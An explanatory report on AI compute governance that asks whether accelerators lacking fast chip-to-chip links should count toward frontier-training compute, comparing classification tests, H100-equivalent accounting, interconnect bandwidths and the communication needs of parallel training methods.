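# Should AI chips without fast chip-to-chip links count as compute for frontier training?

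## What does it mean to count only chips that can be clustered?

AI compute is the capacity of the world's AI chips to do arithmetic. Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount, so many proposals for governing AI focus on the chips, for example by requiring owners to register large clusters, report long training runs or admit inspectors. Following earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists the traits that make chips convenient to regulate. Huge clusters are easy to detect and measure, governments can keep people from getting the chips, and the chips come from few suppliers.

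The reach of such a scheme is the compute it governs divided by all the compute that matters, and that total depends on which chips are counted. One proposed rule, which we call the exclusion, counts only chips that have very fast direct links to one another, such as Nvidia's NVLink, and are in systems built for large clusters. It leaves out cards without such links and chips that buyers install a few at a time.

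### Why training takes so many chips

An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI quickly. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which splits into a vast number of small calculations that a chip can do at the same time. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition of accelerators for its dataset of 500 large systems. If a chip was not already on their list of machine-learning hardware, Pilz and colleagues looked for four features, none of which involves links to other chips: support for the short number formats common in AI training, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, very fast memory, and a record of training a notable model.

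A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day, and no single chip could train one in a human lifetime. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the training of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. The datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) lists twice that because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the work. One H100 at peak speed would need about 1,200 years to train the model. Twenty thousand would need three weeks at peak speed, or eight weeks at 40 per cent of it.

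Memory limits lead to the same conclusion. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model must be split across at least eleven chips just to store its parameters, and in practice across many more, because training also keeps other data in memory.

So developers build clusters. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 accelerators, and Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading systems had grown 1.6-fold a year since 2019. According to Rahman, developers put the chips in one place because the chips can then exchange data over fast connections, one staff can maintain everything, and shared memory makes a run less fragile when hardware fails.

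### A unit that records arithmetic and nothing else

Analysts convert chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) because a simple count would treat old and new accelerators as equal. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. By the same method, one Rubin GPU, Nvidia's current generation, counts as about 8.8 H100e.

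Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because major labs now use them widely in training. It says the choice seldom matters, since a chip usually runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. The choice does matter for Rubin, which equals only about four H100s on NVIDIA's 16-bit figures.

The H100e calculation doesn't include links, so an H100 with its NVLink connectors cut off would still count as one H100e. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications, and the unit also leaves out factors other than links. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X was less useful than the H100 for large-scale training despite a higher speed on paper, and they attribute such gaps to software. They also point to Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market. It has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but comes close to it on some inference work (running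 a finished model for users) because its memory is fast.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that Epoch AI's count of chips from five designers stood above 15 million H100e on 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* limits the Nvidia figures to flagship data-centre chips, leaves out gaming GPUs and rounds the L40, a lesser data-centre product, down to zero. Excluding chips without fast chip-to-chip links therefore removes less from this total than one might think.

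### The tiers of connection

An accelerator gets data fastest from its own memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. The next fastest path is over scale-up links, which directly connect accelerators in one server or rack. Nvidia's version is NVLink, and Google connects its TPUs into "pods" in a comparable way. All the chips that can reach one another over such links form a scale-up domain, which has eight GPUs in a typical H100 server and 72 in Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

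The PCIe bus is the general-purpose connection that cards plug into in almost any server or desktop computer. An accelerator without a scale-up link depends on it to reach even the card beside it. The scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins many servers or racks into a cluster. Only long-distance lines extend beyond the cluster, and ordinary internet connections are among the slowest of these.

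Makers quote link and network speeds differently. They give link speeds in gigabytes per second (GB/s), with both directions added together, but usually give network speeds in gigabits per second (Gb/s), one way. A byte is eight bits. NVIDIA advertises 900 GB/s of bidirectional NVLink bandwidth per H100 GPU. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, breaks this down into 18 links that each carry 25 GB/s in each direction, or 450 GB/s one way. Rahman gives 400 Gb/s and upwards as the standard connection in modern data centres, and 400 Gb/s is 50 GB/s. NVLink is therefore nine times as fast as a 400 Gb/s connection, although the quoted figures of 900 and 400 suggest it is only about twice as fast.

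PCIe figures follow the same convention as link figures, adding both directions together. Zhang's *H100 white paper* lists 128 GB/s for PCIe Gen5, the generation that came with the H100, or 64 GB/s in each direction. NVIDIA describes 3.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) as over 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe Gen6, the next generation, which implies a Gen6 total of roughly 256 GB/s, or 128 GB/s in each direction. Memory bandwidth doesn't need to be halved, because reads and writes share it.

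With everything in gigabytes per second, and one way for all but the memory, the tiers look like this:

| Connection | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the chip's package | 3,350 | 19,200 |
| Scale-up link (NVLink) | 450 | 1,500 |
| PCIe bus | 64 (Gen5) | about 128 (Gen6) |
| Scale-out network, per GPU | 50 | 225 |
| Home internet at 100 Mb/s | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

On Rubin, the network is faster than a single PCIe connection, and NVLink's lead over the network has narrowed from nine times to a little under seven. Blackwell Ultra, which came between the two generations, still had the ninefold gap. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) lists Blackwell Ultra's NVLink bandwidth as 1.8 TB/s (900 GB/s one way) and its network bandwidth as 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s). The largest drop in speed is at the bottom of the table. The 810 GB of Llama parameters would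 take about half a second to cross Rubin's NVLink, under four seconds to cross its network, and 18 hours to cross the home connection.

Older pages give higher figures for Rubin. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, while the company's current product page lists 19.2 TB/s and 3 TB/s. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported the change on 31 October. The June datasheet also lists Rubin's network bandwidth as 0.4 TB/s per GPU with both directions added together, or 1,600 Gb/s one way. StorageReview printed the one-way figure as 1.6 TB/s, which is eight times too high, next to an entry in gigabits. A definition of relevant compute that includes a link speed should state the unit and whether the speed covers one direction or both.

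### Coverage share

Coverage share is governed compute divided by all the compute judged relevant, with both measured in H100e. Compute is governed when its owner falls under the scheme's rules. The difficult part is judging which compute is relevant.

Suppose a scheme binds the large cloud companies and AI developers, whose chips nearly all have fast links, while many of the chips outside it are cards without such links, scattered over offices, universities and small firms. If an analyst leaves those cards out of the count, total compute falls but the compute governed by the scheme hardly changes. The scheme's coverage share therefore rises, even though it binds no more owners and its inspectors have access to no more sites.

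Excluding poorly linked chips can also lower a scheme's coverage share. Some of the excluded chips will belong to owners whom the scheme binds, and those chips leave both the numerator and the denominator. The share rises only if the scheme covers a smaller fraction of the excluded chips than of all chips, and it would fall if the scheme covered a larger fraction. Either way, the change doesn't reflect anything the scheme has done, so the exclusion has to be justified as a claim about which chips can contribute to frontier training.

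### Two forms of the exclusion

That claim comes in two forms, which rest on different facts.

The link form leaves out every chip that has no scale-up link. The product's datasheet normally shows whether a chip has one, and this doesn't change during the chip's life, since an owner cannot add NVLink to a card that Nvidia made without it.

The node form leaves out chips sold in small nodes, whatever links they have. A node is one self-contained group of accelerators, from a single server to a small site. An analyst needs shipment records or knowledge of the sites to apply this form, because it depends on how the chips were sold or installed. A chip's classification can also change later, because the owner may buy more nodes and a network to join them. Pilz and colleagues estimate that upgrading an inadequate network costs roughly 10 to 20 per cent as much as the whole system, so they kept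 systems with enough arithmetic speed but poor networking in their dataset.

The two forms give opposite answers in some ordinary cases. If a university department has a single eight-GPU H100 server, the link form counts its chips because they have fast links, but the node form does not because the department has no other servers to cluster them with. If a company uses InfiniBand to join ten thousand cards that have no scale-up links, the node form counts them and the link form does not.

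The node form also needs a number for "small", and published thresholds differ widely. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement, analysed by Rahman, that would require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100e. Two Rubin GPUs exceed that threshold. Pilz and colleagues included only systems with at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance, or about 2,000 H100e in March 2025.

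The short case for either form is that chips without fast links do not train frontier models today. Kryś and colleagues stress that training at the largest scale depends heavily on fast interconnects, as well as on raw arithmetic speed. Epoch AI notes that most Nvidia AI chips are in servers, which training requires, and that the 72-GPU rack is by far the most popular form of the Blackwell generation. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a think-tank study from before the release of GPT-5, observed that developers typically trained cutting-edge models on tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs. It estimated that these would be about three times as fast as consumer GPUs at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. If the total should measure the capacity to train frontier models, counting gaming cards inflates it.

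However, the threefold gap is weaker support for excluding consumer cards than it seems. IAPS attributed their disadvantage mainly to lower arithmetic speed and slower memory, and H100e already corrects for arithmetic speed. Excluding such a card entirely would be justified only if its lack of fast chip-to-chip links, apart from its slowness, made it close to useless for frontier training.

One argument against excluding such chips is that they might be able to train frontier models after all. In low-communication training, nodes work separately for many steps and only occasionally exchange compressed updates. Kryś and colleagues estimate that this cuts traffic between chips by a factor of a thousand or more, and Rahman notes that in theory the methods could reduce the required bandwidth to below 100 Mb/s, the speed of the home connection in the table. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*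 (2026) cites start-ups that had pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and Rahman cites a later run, Covenant-72B, with 72 billion. Both are much smaller than Llama 3.1-405B, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* leaves open whether the methods can keep up with the frontier.

IAPS also reached a mixed view of consumer cards, by different reasoning. It judged that a large stockpile of them would fall short of parity with the frontier but would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the compute expected at the time for GPT-5. Nobody has settled how few chips a node can have and still be worth including in such a run. Kryś and colleagues list the smallest "useful unit of compute" for decentralised training as an open question, and setting a threshold for the node form of the exclusion requires an answer.

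## Which chips would the exclusion leave out?

To apply the exclusion to real products, an analyst needs a test that each chip either passes or fails. There are four plausible ones:

- The port test counts a chip if it has a connector for a scale-up link.
- The speed test counts a chip if its scale-up link reaches a set speed.
- The domain test counts a chip if the maker sells it in a scale-up domain of at least a set size.
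- The installation test counts a chip if its owner has in fact put it in a large cluster.

The port and speed tests apply the link form of the exclusion. The domain and installation tests apply the node form.

### The data behind each test

The port test needs the least information, usually one line of a public datasheet. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition PCIe Gen5 GPU*, a server maker's guide to one of Nvidia's current cards, lists NVLink support as "No". Epoch AI's *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024) gathers specifications for many accelerators in a file anyone can download.

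But a chip's port may go unused. Nvidia sold the H100 as an SXM module, which mounts on a board wired for NVLink, and as a PCIe card for ordinary servers. According to the card's product brief from NVIDIA (2022), three bridges can connect it to one adjacent card, and the connectors have removable caps for buyers who don't want the bridges. A card with its caps on passes the port test even though PCIe is its only connection. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know how many bridges Nvidia sold, or look inside the servers.

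The speed test also relies on datasheets, which are less dependable about numbers. The H100 brief gives the bridged pair 900 GB/s in its overview and 600 GB/s in its table. The table is right, since it lists 48 lanes at 100 Gb/s each, which total 600 GB/s, or 300 GB/s one way. For the newer B200, Lenovo Press lists NVLink at 900 GB/s and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 1,800 GB/s, because the first figure is one-way and the second adds both directions.

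Official figures can also be hard to find. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a would-be buyer said they had found specifications only on unofficial sites and was told to contact Nvidia's sales team. The buyer had found a listing by the reseller Viperatech that shows the H20 with the full 900 GB/s of NVLink, but also with up to 900 trillion 16-bit operations per second, several times its real speed.

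To apply the domain test, an analyst must know which product each chip went into. Lenovo Press lists the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, on boards of four and of eight GPUs. Catalogues like this don't show how many of each board customers bought, and only Nvidia and the server makers have those records. An analyst also can't infer the size of the domain from the number of chips in a box. Supermicro's *NVIDIA L40S Systems* lists the L40S, a data-centre card without NVLink, in servers with up to ten cards and in a blade chassis with up to 20, but each card is still a domain of one.

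Google and Amazon pose a different problem for the domain test. They design their own accelerators, and *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), notes that they generally rent these out through the cloud. When there is no sale to classify, the analyst has to find out how the company wired its own data centres.

The installation test comes closest to measuring what matters for governance, but its data are the hardest to get. Owners and cloud operators know where their chips are, but governments mostly don't. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that the United States has no effective oversight of where AI chips go after export, and recommends chips that can verify their own location. The method it describes would show which country a chip is in, but not whether the chip is in a cluster of 50,000 or a university basement.

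### The tests applied to hard cases

The table below applies the port, speed and domain tests, with illustrative thresholds of 300 GB/s one way and eight chips. It leaves out the installation test because that result depends on the owner, not the product. The last column uses the definition from the *AI 2027* compute forecast, which ignores links and is explained at the end of this section.

| Chip, as supplied | Scale-up link (GB/s, one way) | Chips in the domain | Tests failed | *AI 2027* definition |
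|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, eight-GPU server | 450 | 8 | None | Counted |
| H100 SXM, four-GPU server | 450 | 4 | Domain | Counted |
| H100 PCIe, bridged pair | 300 | 2 | Domain | Counted |
| H20, eight-GPU server | 450 | 8 | None | Left out |
| L40S card | No link | 1 | Port, speed, domain | Counted |
| RTX PRO 6000 card | No link | 1 | Port, speed, domain | Counted |
| GB200 or GB300 NVL72 rack | 900 | 72 | None | Counted |
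| Google TPU v5e pod | 200 | Up to 256 | Speed | Left out |
| Google TPUv7 pod | Over 300 | Up to 9,216 | None | Counted |
| Amazon Trainium2, linked servers | Over 300 | 64 | None | Counted |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, CloudMatrix 384 | Over 300 | 384 | None | Counted |

The H20 passes every test in the table because Nvidia kept its NVLink at full speed when it reduced the chip's arithmetic speed. The L40S fails every test, even though Nvidia rates it at 733 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which is 37 per cent of the H100's rate and more than twice the H20's.

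The RTX PRO 6000 has even more computing power. Lenovo Press gives its 8-bit peak as 2,000 trillion operations per second. That figure evidently assumes sparsity, because it is half the 4-bit figure for the workstation version, which NVIDIA says assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the card's peak is about 1,000 trillion, or half an H100's. Under the port test, excluding two RTX PRO 6000s removes one H100e from the total, while adding one takes about seven H20s. The United States still restricts exports of the card, which Lenovo Press marks as "Controlled".

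### Picking a number for the speed test

The threshold of 300 GB/s is the highest that still includes the A100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2021. *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights for Foundation Models* (2024) lists one-way NVLink speeds of 300 GB/s for the A100, 450 for the H200 and 900 for the B200. A threshold of 400 GB/s would exclude bridged H100 cards, which can each link to only one neighbour, but it would also exclude every A100, including those in eight-GPU servers. No speed threshold can separate bridged H100s from A100s, because their links have the same speed.

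Lowering the threshold to 200 GB/s would include the TPU v5e and the H800, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the v5e's link speed as 1.6 TB/s, which needs correcting. That would make it nearly as fast as the B200's link, on a chip with less than a tenth of the B200's arithmetic throughput. The number makes sense as 1.6 terabits per second, which is 200 GB/s. Under the higher threshold, an analyst who used the printed figure would count every v5e when all of them should be excluded.

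Any fixed speed threshold would also become outdated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists 300 GB/s for NVLink on the V100, an older Nvidia chip, which is 150 GB/s one way. PCIe Gen6 already reaches about 128 GB/s one way, and each recent generation of PCIe has doubled the speed of the one before. One more doubling would make PCIe faster than the v5e's link. A speed test therefore has to specify a scale-up link, or a low threshold will eventually include cards that have only PCIe. Raising the threshold with each generation would instead drop old chips from the total even though they still do the same work.

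### The same chip on both sides of the line

Much of the disagreement between the tests comes from treating link speed as a property of the chip, when it also depends on the system around the chip. The SXM and PCIe versions of the H100 use the same processor design. NVIDIA rates the PCIe card at about three-quarters of the SXM module's arithmetic speed and two-thirds of its NVLink speed. The two differ more in domain size, because the SXM module's board connects eight GPUs and the PCIe card's bridges connect two.

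The H200 is a clearer example because its PCIe version keeps the full link speed. Express Computer Systems, a reseller, lists both the PCIe and SXM versions with 900 GB/s of NVLink per GPU, but the PCIe version's bridge joins only two or four cards. The PCIe card therefore passes the port and speed tests, like the SXM module, but fails a domain test that requires eight linked GPUs.

The number of Blackwell GPUs connected by NVLink varies widely by product. Manuals.plus describes the GB200 NVL4, a unit with four NVLink-connected Blackwell GPUs that Lenovo puts in machines for scientific computing. The NVL72 rack connects 72. If the exclusion set a minimum size for a group of linked chips, any minimum from five to 72 would count the Blackwell GPUs in the rack and leave out those in the NVL4.

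Huawei has also increased the number of chips in each fast-linked domain. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, NVLink is over ten times faster than the PCIe 4.0 connection used with the Ascend 910C, and Huawei developed its own link, the Unified Bus, to address the gap. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of these chips. The older Ascend 910B typically came in eight-chip servers, so a domain threshold of 16 would exclude it but include the 910C in CloudMatrix. A 910C connected only by PCIe would fail the speed and domain tests that it passes in CloudMatrix.

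An analyst who works from a list of chips will misclassify some of them unless the list has a separate entry for each form in which a chip is sold. The analyst also has to estimate how many chips were sold in each form and, for the H100 PCIe, guess how many cards were connected with NVLink bridges.

### A small server is not a small cluster

A more basic weakness of the domain test is that large clusters are built from small servers. NVIDIA lists the H100 SXM only in systems of four or eight GPUs. A cluster of 20,000 H100s in eight-GPU servers has 2,500 separate scale-up domains, which exchange data through the servers' network cards. A minimum domain size of nine GPUs would exclude the whole cluster, while a minimum of eight would include it but exclude the same chips in four-GPU servers.

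The Otus supercomputer is a real example of the four-GPU case. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) describes 27 GPU nodes, each with four H100 SXMs joined by NVLink, for a total of 108 GPUs. All of them pass the port and speed tests but fail a domain test with a threshold of eight. Whether they pass the installation test depends on how "large" is defined. Otus is well above the 16 H100e at which Scher and colleagues would require registration, but far below the roughly 2,000 H100e that Pilz and colleagues required for their dataset.

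Nvidia was considering the B30A, a Blackwell chip with half the performance of its flagship B300, for sale to China. IFP expected it to come in both eight-GPU and 72-GPU systems. One CloudMatrix 384 might outperform one B30A server because it has more chips, but IFP called that comparison misleading, since buyers can easily network GPU servers into larger clusters. It argued that price for performance and the number of chips a company can make matter more. A domain test has the same flaw because it ranks a 384-chip system above any number of eight-chip servers.

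Cards without any scale-up link can join a cluster in the same way. *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights for Foundation Models* gives each H200 an InfiniBand connection of 50 GB/s. The RTX PRO 6000 could use all of that bandwidth, since its PCIe Gen5 interface carries 64 GB/s in each direction. The L40S could not, because its PCIe Gen4 interface carries only 32 GB/s, but it can still join a cluster over a slower connection.

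Sellers have marketed such cards for large-scale work. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA L40S 48GB PCIe Gen4 Passive GPU* advertises that systems with eight L40 GPUs can train models of up to 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 350 of the 384 gigabytes of memory on eight 48-gigabyte cards, which leaves little for everything else that training has to store, so the claim is plausible only if many servers work together. Although it is an advertisement rather than a training result, it is evidence against the idea that a card sold in small servers must be meant for small jobs.

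A chip's stated purpose is no better a guide to its use than the size of its server. Nvidia optimised the H20 for inference, but IFP judged that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had probably already assembled a large H20 cluster, because Tencent's account of its Hunyuan-Large model suggested that it had trained the model on H20s. IFP inferred the cluster's size from how long the training would have taken on a smaller one, so the case is not certain. If IFP is right, those chips would have appeared in sales records as eight-GPU inference servers.

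"Small node" thus describes what a customer bought and doesn't limit what the customer can build, as long as the servers have network cards and the customer can pay for a network to join them. The node form works as intended only with the installation test, and it then depends on information that owners hold.

### A definition that ignores links

Another option is to set a minimum for arithmetic performance and ignore the links between chips. Dean (2025) did this to estimate the world's stock of AI compute in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress. The estimate counts chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4.

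TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's die in square millimetres. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the H100 about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16) and its density is about 19.4. The A100, with 312 trillion operations per second and a die of 826 square millimetres, has a TPP of 4,992 and a density of 6. Dean set the floor just below the A100 and summarised it as at least a quarter of the H100's efficiency.

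Several of the hard cases now change sides:

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 733 × 8 | 5,864 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1,000 × 8 | 8,000 | Yes |
| TPU v5e | 197 × 16 | 3,152 | No |
| H20 | Under a sixth of the H200's 15,800 | Below 2,650 | No |

The H20 figure comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which puts the H200's processing power at over six times the H20's. Density doesn't justify excluding the L40S or the RTX PRO 6000. For its density to fall below 4, the L40S would need a die larger than 1,466 square millimetres, and the RTX PRO 6000 would need one larger than 2,000. The H100's die, one of the largest in production, is little more than half the size required for the L40S.

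Dean's definition is easy to apply. It uses each chip's speed and die area, so an H100 counts the same whether it is in a 20,000-GPU cluster or on a shelf. The definition also suits Dean's forecast, which covers all AI work, not only training. Dean expected the leading AI company to devote 35 per cent of its compute to research experiments by the end of 2027 and another 20 per cent to generating training data. A company can spread much of that work over separate machines, so excluding chips from the forecast because they lack NVLink would make little sense.

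The arithmetic floor in Dean's definition also excludes the H20, although it has full-speed NVLink and comes in the standard eight-GPU server. IFP reported Chinese orders for about 1.3 million H20s. At a seventh of an H100 each, they would add up to roughly 190,000 H100e, nearly as much as the Colossus cluster. H100e already corrects for slow arithmetic, so the floor removes compute that the unit would have measured correctly.

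An analyst could combine the two approaches and require both a scale-up port and a TPP of at least 4,000. The total would then consist mostly of H100s, H200s, Blackwells, recent TPUs, Trainium2s and Ascends. It would leave out the L40S and RTX PRO 6000 because they lack scale-up ports. It would also leave out the H20 and TPU v5e because their TPP is too low, even though a single scale-up domain can link up to eight H20s or 256 v5es.

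## Why does training a frontier model need fast links between chips?

Developers train a model in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text forward through the model and compare its predictions with the real text. They then work backwards to calculate the gradient, which is the change each parameter needs, and update the parameters. In a frontier run, thousands of chips split the work of each step and exchange intermediate results. The way the developer divides the work determines how much the chips exchange and how fast their links must be.

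### What training keeps in memory

Parameters are only a small part of what training stores. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, lists what Llama 3.1-405B needs:

| Item | Gigabytes | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 810 | 2 |
| Gradients | 1,620 | 4 |
| Optimiser state | 4,860 | 12 |
| Activations (8K-token sequence) | 5,575 | Varies |
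| Total | 12,865 | |

The optimiser turns gradients into parameter updates. The usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, and developers normally also store a high-precision copy of the parameter. Each of these three values takes four bytes. Activations are intermediate results that chips save during the forward pass and reuse during the backward pass. Developers can reduce the memory activations use by recalculating some of them when needed.

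The first three items come to 18 bytes per parameter, or 16 if the developer stores gradients in 16-bit numbers. At 16 bytes, the training state of Llama 3.1-405B takes up 6,480 gigabytes and would fill the memory of 81 H100s, while everything in the table would fill the memory of 161.

### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each replica (a full copy of the model) processes a different part of the batch. The replicas then combine their gradients in an all-reduce, an operation that gives every participant the sum of everyone's values, so that they all make the same update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that in an all-reduce over N chips, each chip must receive at least 2(N − 1)/N values for every value in the sum, or nearly two when N is large. Data parallelism needs an all-reduce only once per step, so the scale-out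 network can usually handle it. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) therefore treats a large training system as many scale-up domains that each hold a complete model and synchronise gradients with one another.

Data parallelism has two limits. Beyond a certain batch size, more text per step barely improves the update, which limits how many replicas are useful. Each replica also has to hold the whole model. One variant saves memory by splitting the training state across the replicas, but each chip then has to fetch parameters as it needs them, which adds traffic between chips.

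Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the next few, and so on. Each group sends the activations for every token (a word or part of a word) to the next group, which sends back the corresponding gradients. The amount of data is small enough that it can also cross the network.

The main drawback of pipeline parallelism is idle time, because later groups must wait for the first results. Developers cut each replica's share of the batch into m smaller pieces to keep more groups busy. With P groups and a simple schedule, chips are idle for (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time, which is 48 per cent for 16 groups and 16 pieces. If each group instead holds eight separate slices of the model and each piece passes through the group eight times, the idle share falls to about 10 per cent, but traffic between groups increases. Newer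 schedules can eliminate the idle time, but they need about twice as many pieces as groups.

Pipelining also can't divide a single layer, and larger models mostly have larger layers. For example, Llama 3.1-405B has 5.8 times as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter version but only 1.6 times as many layers (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025, *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*).

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Each chip holds a slice of every matrix in the layer and calculates part of the result, and an all-reduce combines the parts. Every layer needs several all-reduces, and the chips generally can't continue until each one finishes. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up domain. According to *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025), the first version of NVLink, which had five times the bandwidth of PCIe, made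 tensor parallelism across several GPUs practical.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Some layers in these models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The developer puts different experts on different chips, so in every such layer, each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then gets the results back. This pattern, called all-to-all, also works best inside a scale-up domain.

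Large runs combine these methods. Arfeen and colleagues describe how developers usually do this for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The developer sizes tensor parallelism to match the scale-up domain, adds just enough pipeline groups to make the model fit in memory, and uses the remaining chips for more replicas. Each replica typically uses between 128 and 2,000 GPUs.

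### How long tensor parallelism spends communicating

The delay from a slow link is easiest to calculate for tensor parallelism in a dense transformer, the standard design for language models. Let h be the model's width, the number of values that represent each token between layers. Let n be the number of chips that share a layer, F the operations per second each chip achieves while computing, and B the one-way bandwidth of its link in bytes per second.

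A transformer layer has an attention block, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In a model of width h, their matrices have about 4h² and 8h² parameters, or 12h² per layer. Llama 3.1-405B has a width of 16,384 and 126 layers, so this formula gives 12 × 16,384² × 126, or about 406 billion parameters, close to the actual 405 billion.

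Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Each layer therefore needs 72h² operations per token. If n chips share this work, the computing time is 72h²/(nF).

Each block needs one all-reduce on the way forward and one on the way back, so a layer needs four. Each all-reduce sums h values per token, at two bytes each, and every chip sends 2(n − 1)/n times that amount. The total is 4 × 2h × 2(n − 1)/n, or 16h(n − 1)/n bytes per token, and sending it takes 16h(n − 1)/(nB) seconds. Dividing this by the computing time gives:

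communication time ÷ computing time = 16(n − 1)F/(72hB) ≈ 0.22(n − 1)F/(hB)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas give the same result. For one block split in this way, they give total traffic of 4h(n − 1) values per token. At two bytes per value, two blocks send 16h(n − 1) bytes per token, spread over n chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also note that a model can run its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, which would leave two all-reduces per layer and halve the ratio.

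This example assumes eight chips, a width of 16,384 and a speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. That speed is about 40 per cent of an H100's 16-bit peak. Meta achieved 41 per cent when it trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,000 H100s, according to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025).

| Connection | One-way speed (GB/s) | Communication ÷ computing | Speed if nothing overlaps |
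|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVLink | 450 | 8% | 92% |
| H800 NVLink | 200 | 19% | 84% |
| PCIe Gen5 | 64 | 59% | 63% |
| 400 Gb/s network | 50 | 76% | 57% |

The last column compares each connection with an infinitely fast one, assuming that chips never compute and communicate at the same time. On that assumption, eight H100s connected by PCIe instead of NVLink would train about two-thirds as fast.

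The ratio depends on F as well as B, so a slower chip can reach the same ratio with a slower link. At the same 40 per cent of peak, the RTX PRO 6000, which has about half the H100's arithmetic speed, has a ratio of about 30 per cent over PCIe Gen5, and the L40S has a ratio of about 44 per cent over PCIe Gen4. Both cards would lose a smaller share of their speed over PCIe than a full-speed H100 would. Setting the same minimum link speed for every chip does not account for this difference.

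These figures are best cases for the links because they use advertised speeds. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) makes the general point that the bandwidth a run achieves can differ from the hardware's specifications. PCIe cards may also have to share the bus with network traffic.

The same method gives the traffic for a whole step. Suppose 16,384 H100s train Llama 3.1-405B on 16 million tokens per step, with 16 pipeline groups of eight chips in each replica. That makes 128 replicas, and each step takes about 5.9 seconds of computation.

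| Method | Each chip sends, per step | Time over NVLink | Time over a 400 Gb/s network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 226 GB | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Data parallelism | 13 GB | 0.03 s | 0.25 s |
| Pipeline parallelism | 1 GB | 0.002 s | 0.02 s |

Tensor parallelism accounts for about 94 per cent of the data sent between chips, and it is the only one of the three forms of parallelism that needs NVLink. Communication for the other two would take up less than 5 per cent of the time of each training step, even over the network.

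In this example, a developer without NVLink would do better to keep n at eight and accept the slower all-reduces than to use less tensor parallelism. Reducing n to 2 would cut the ratio over PCIe Gen5 to 8 per cent, the same as for eight chips with NVLink, but it would also divide the 128 chips of each replica into 64 pipeline groups. Each replica has only about 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens to process per step, so with one sequence per piece, the simple schedule would leave chips idle 80 per cent of the time. Passing each piece through the groups more than once would hardly help, because each group would hold only about two layers.

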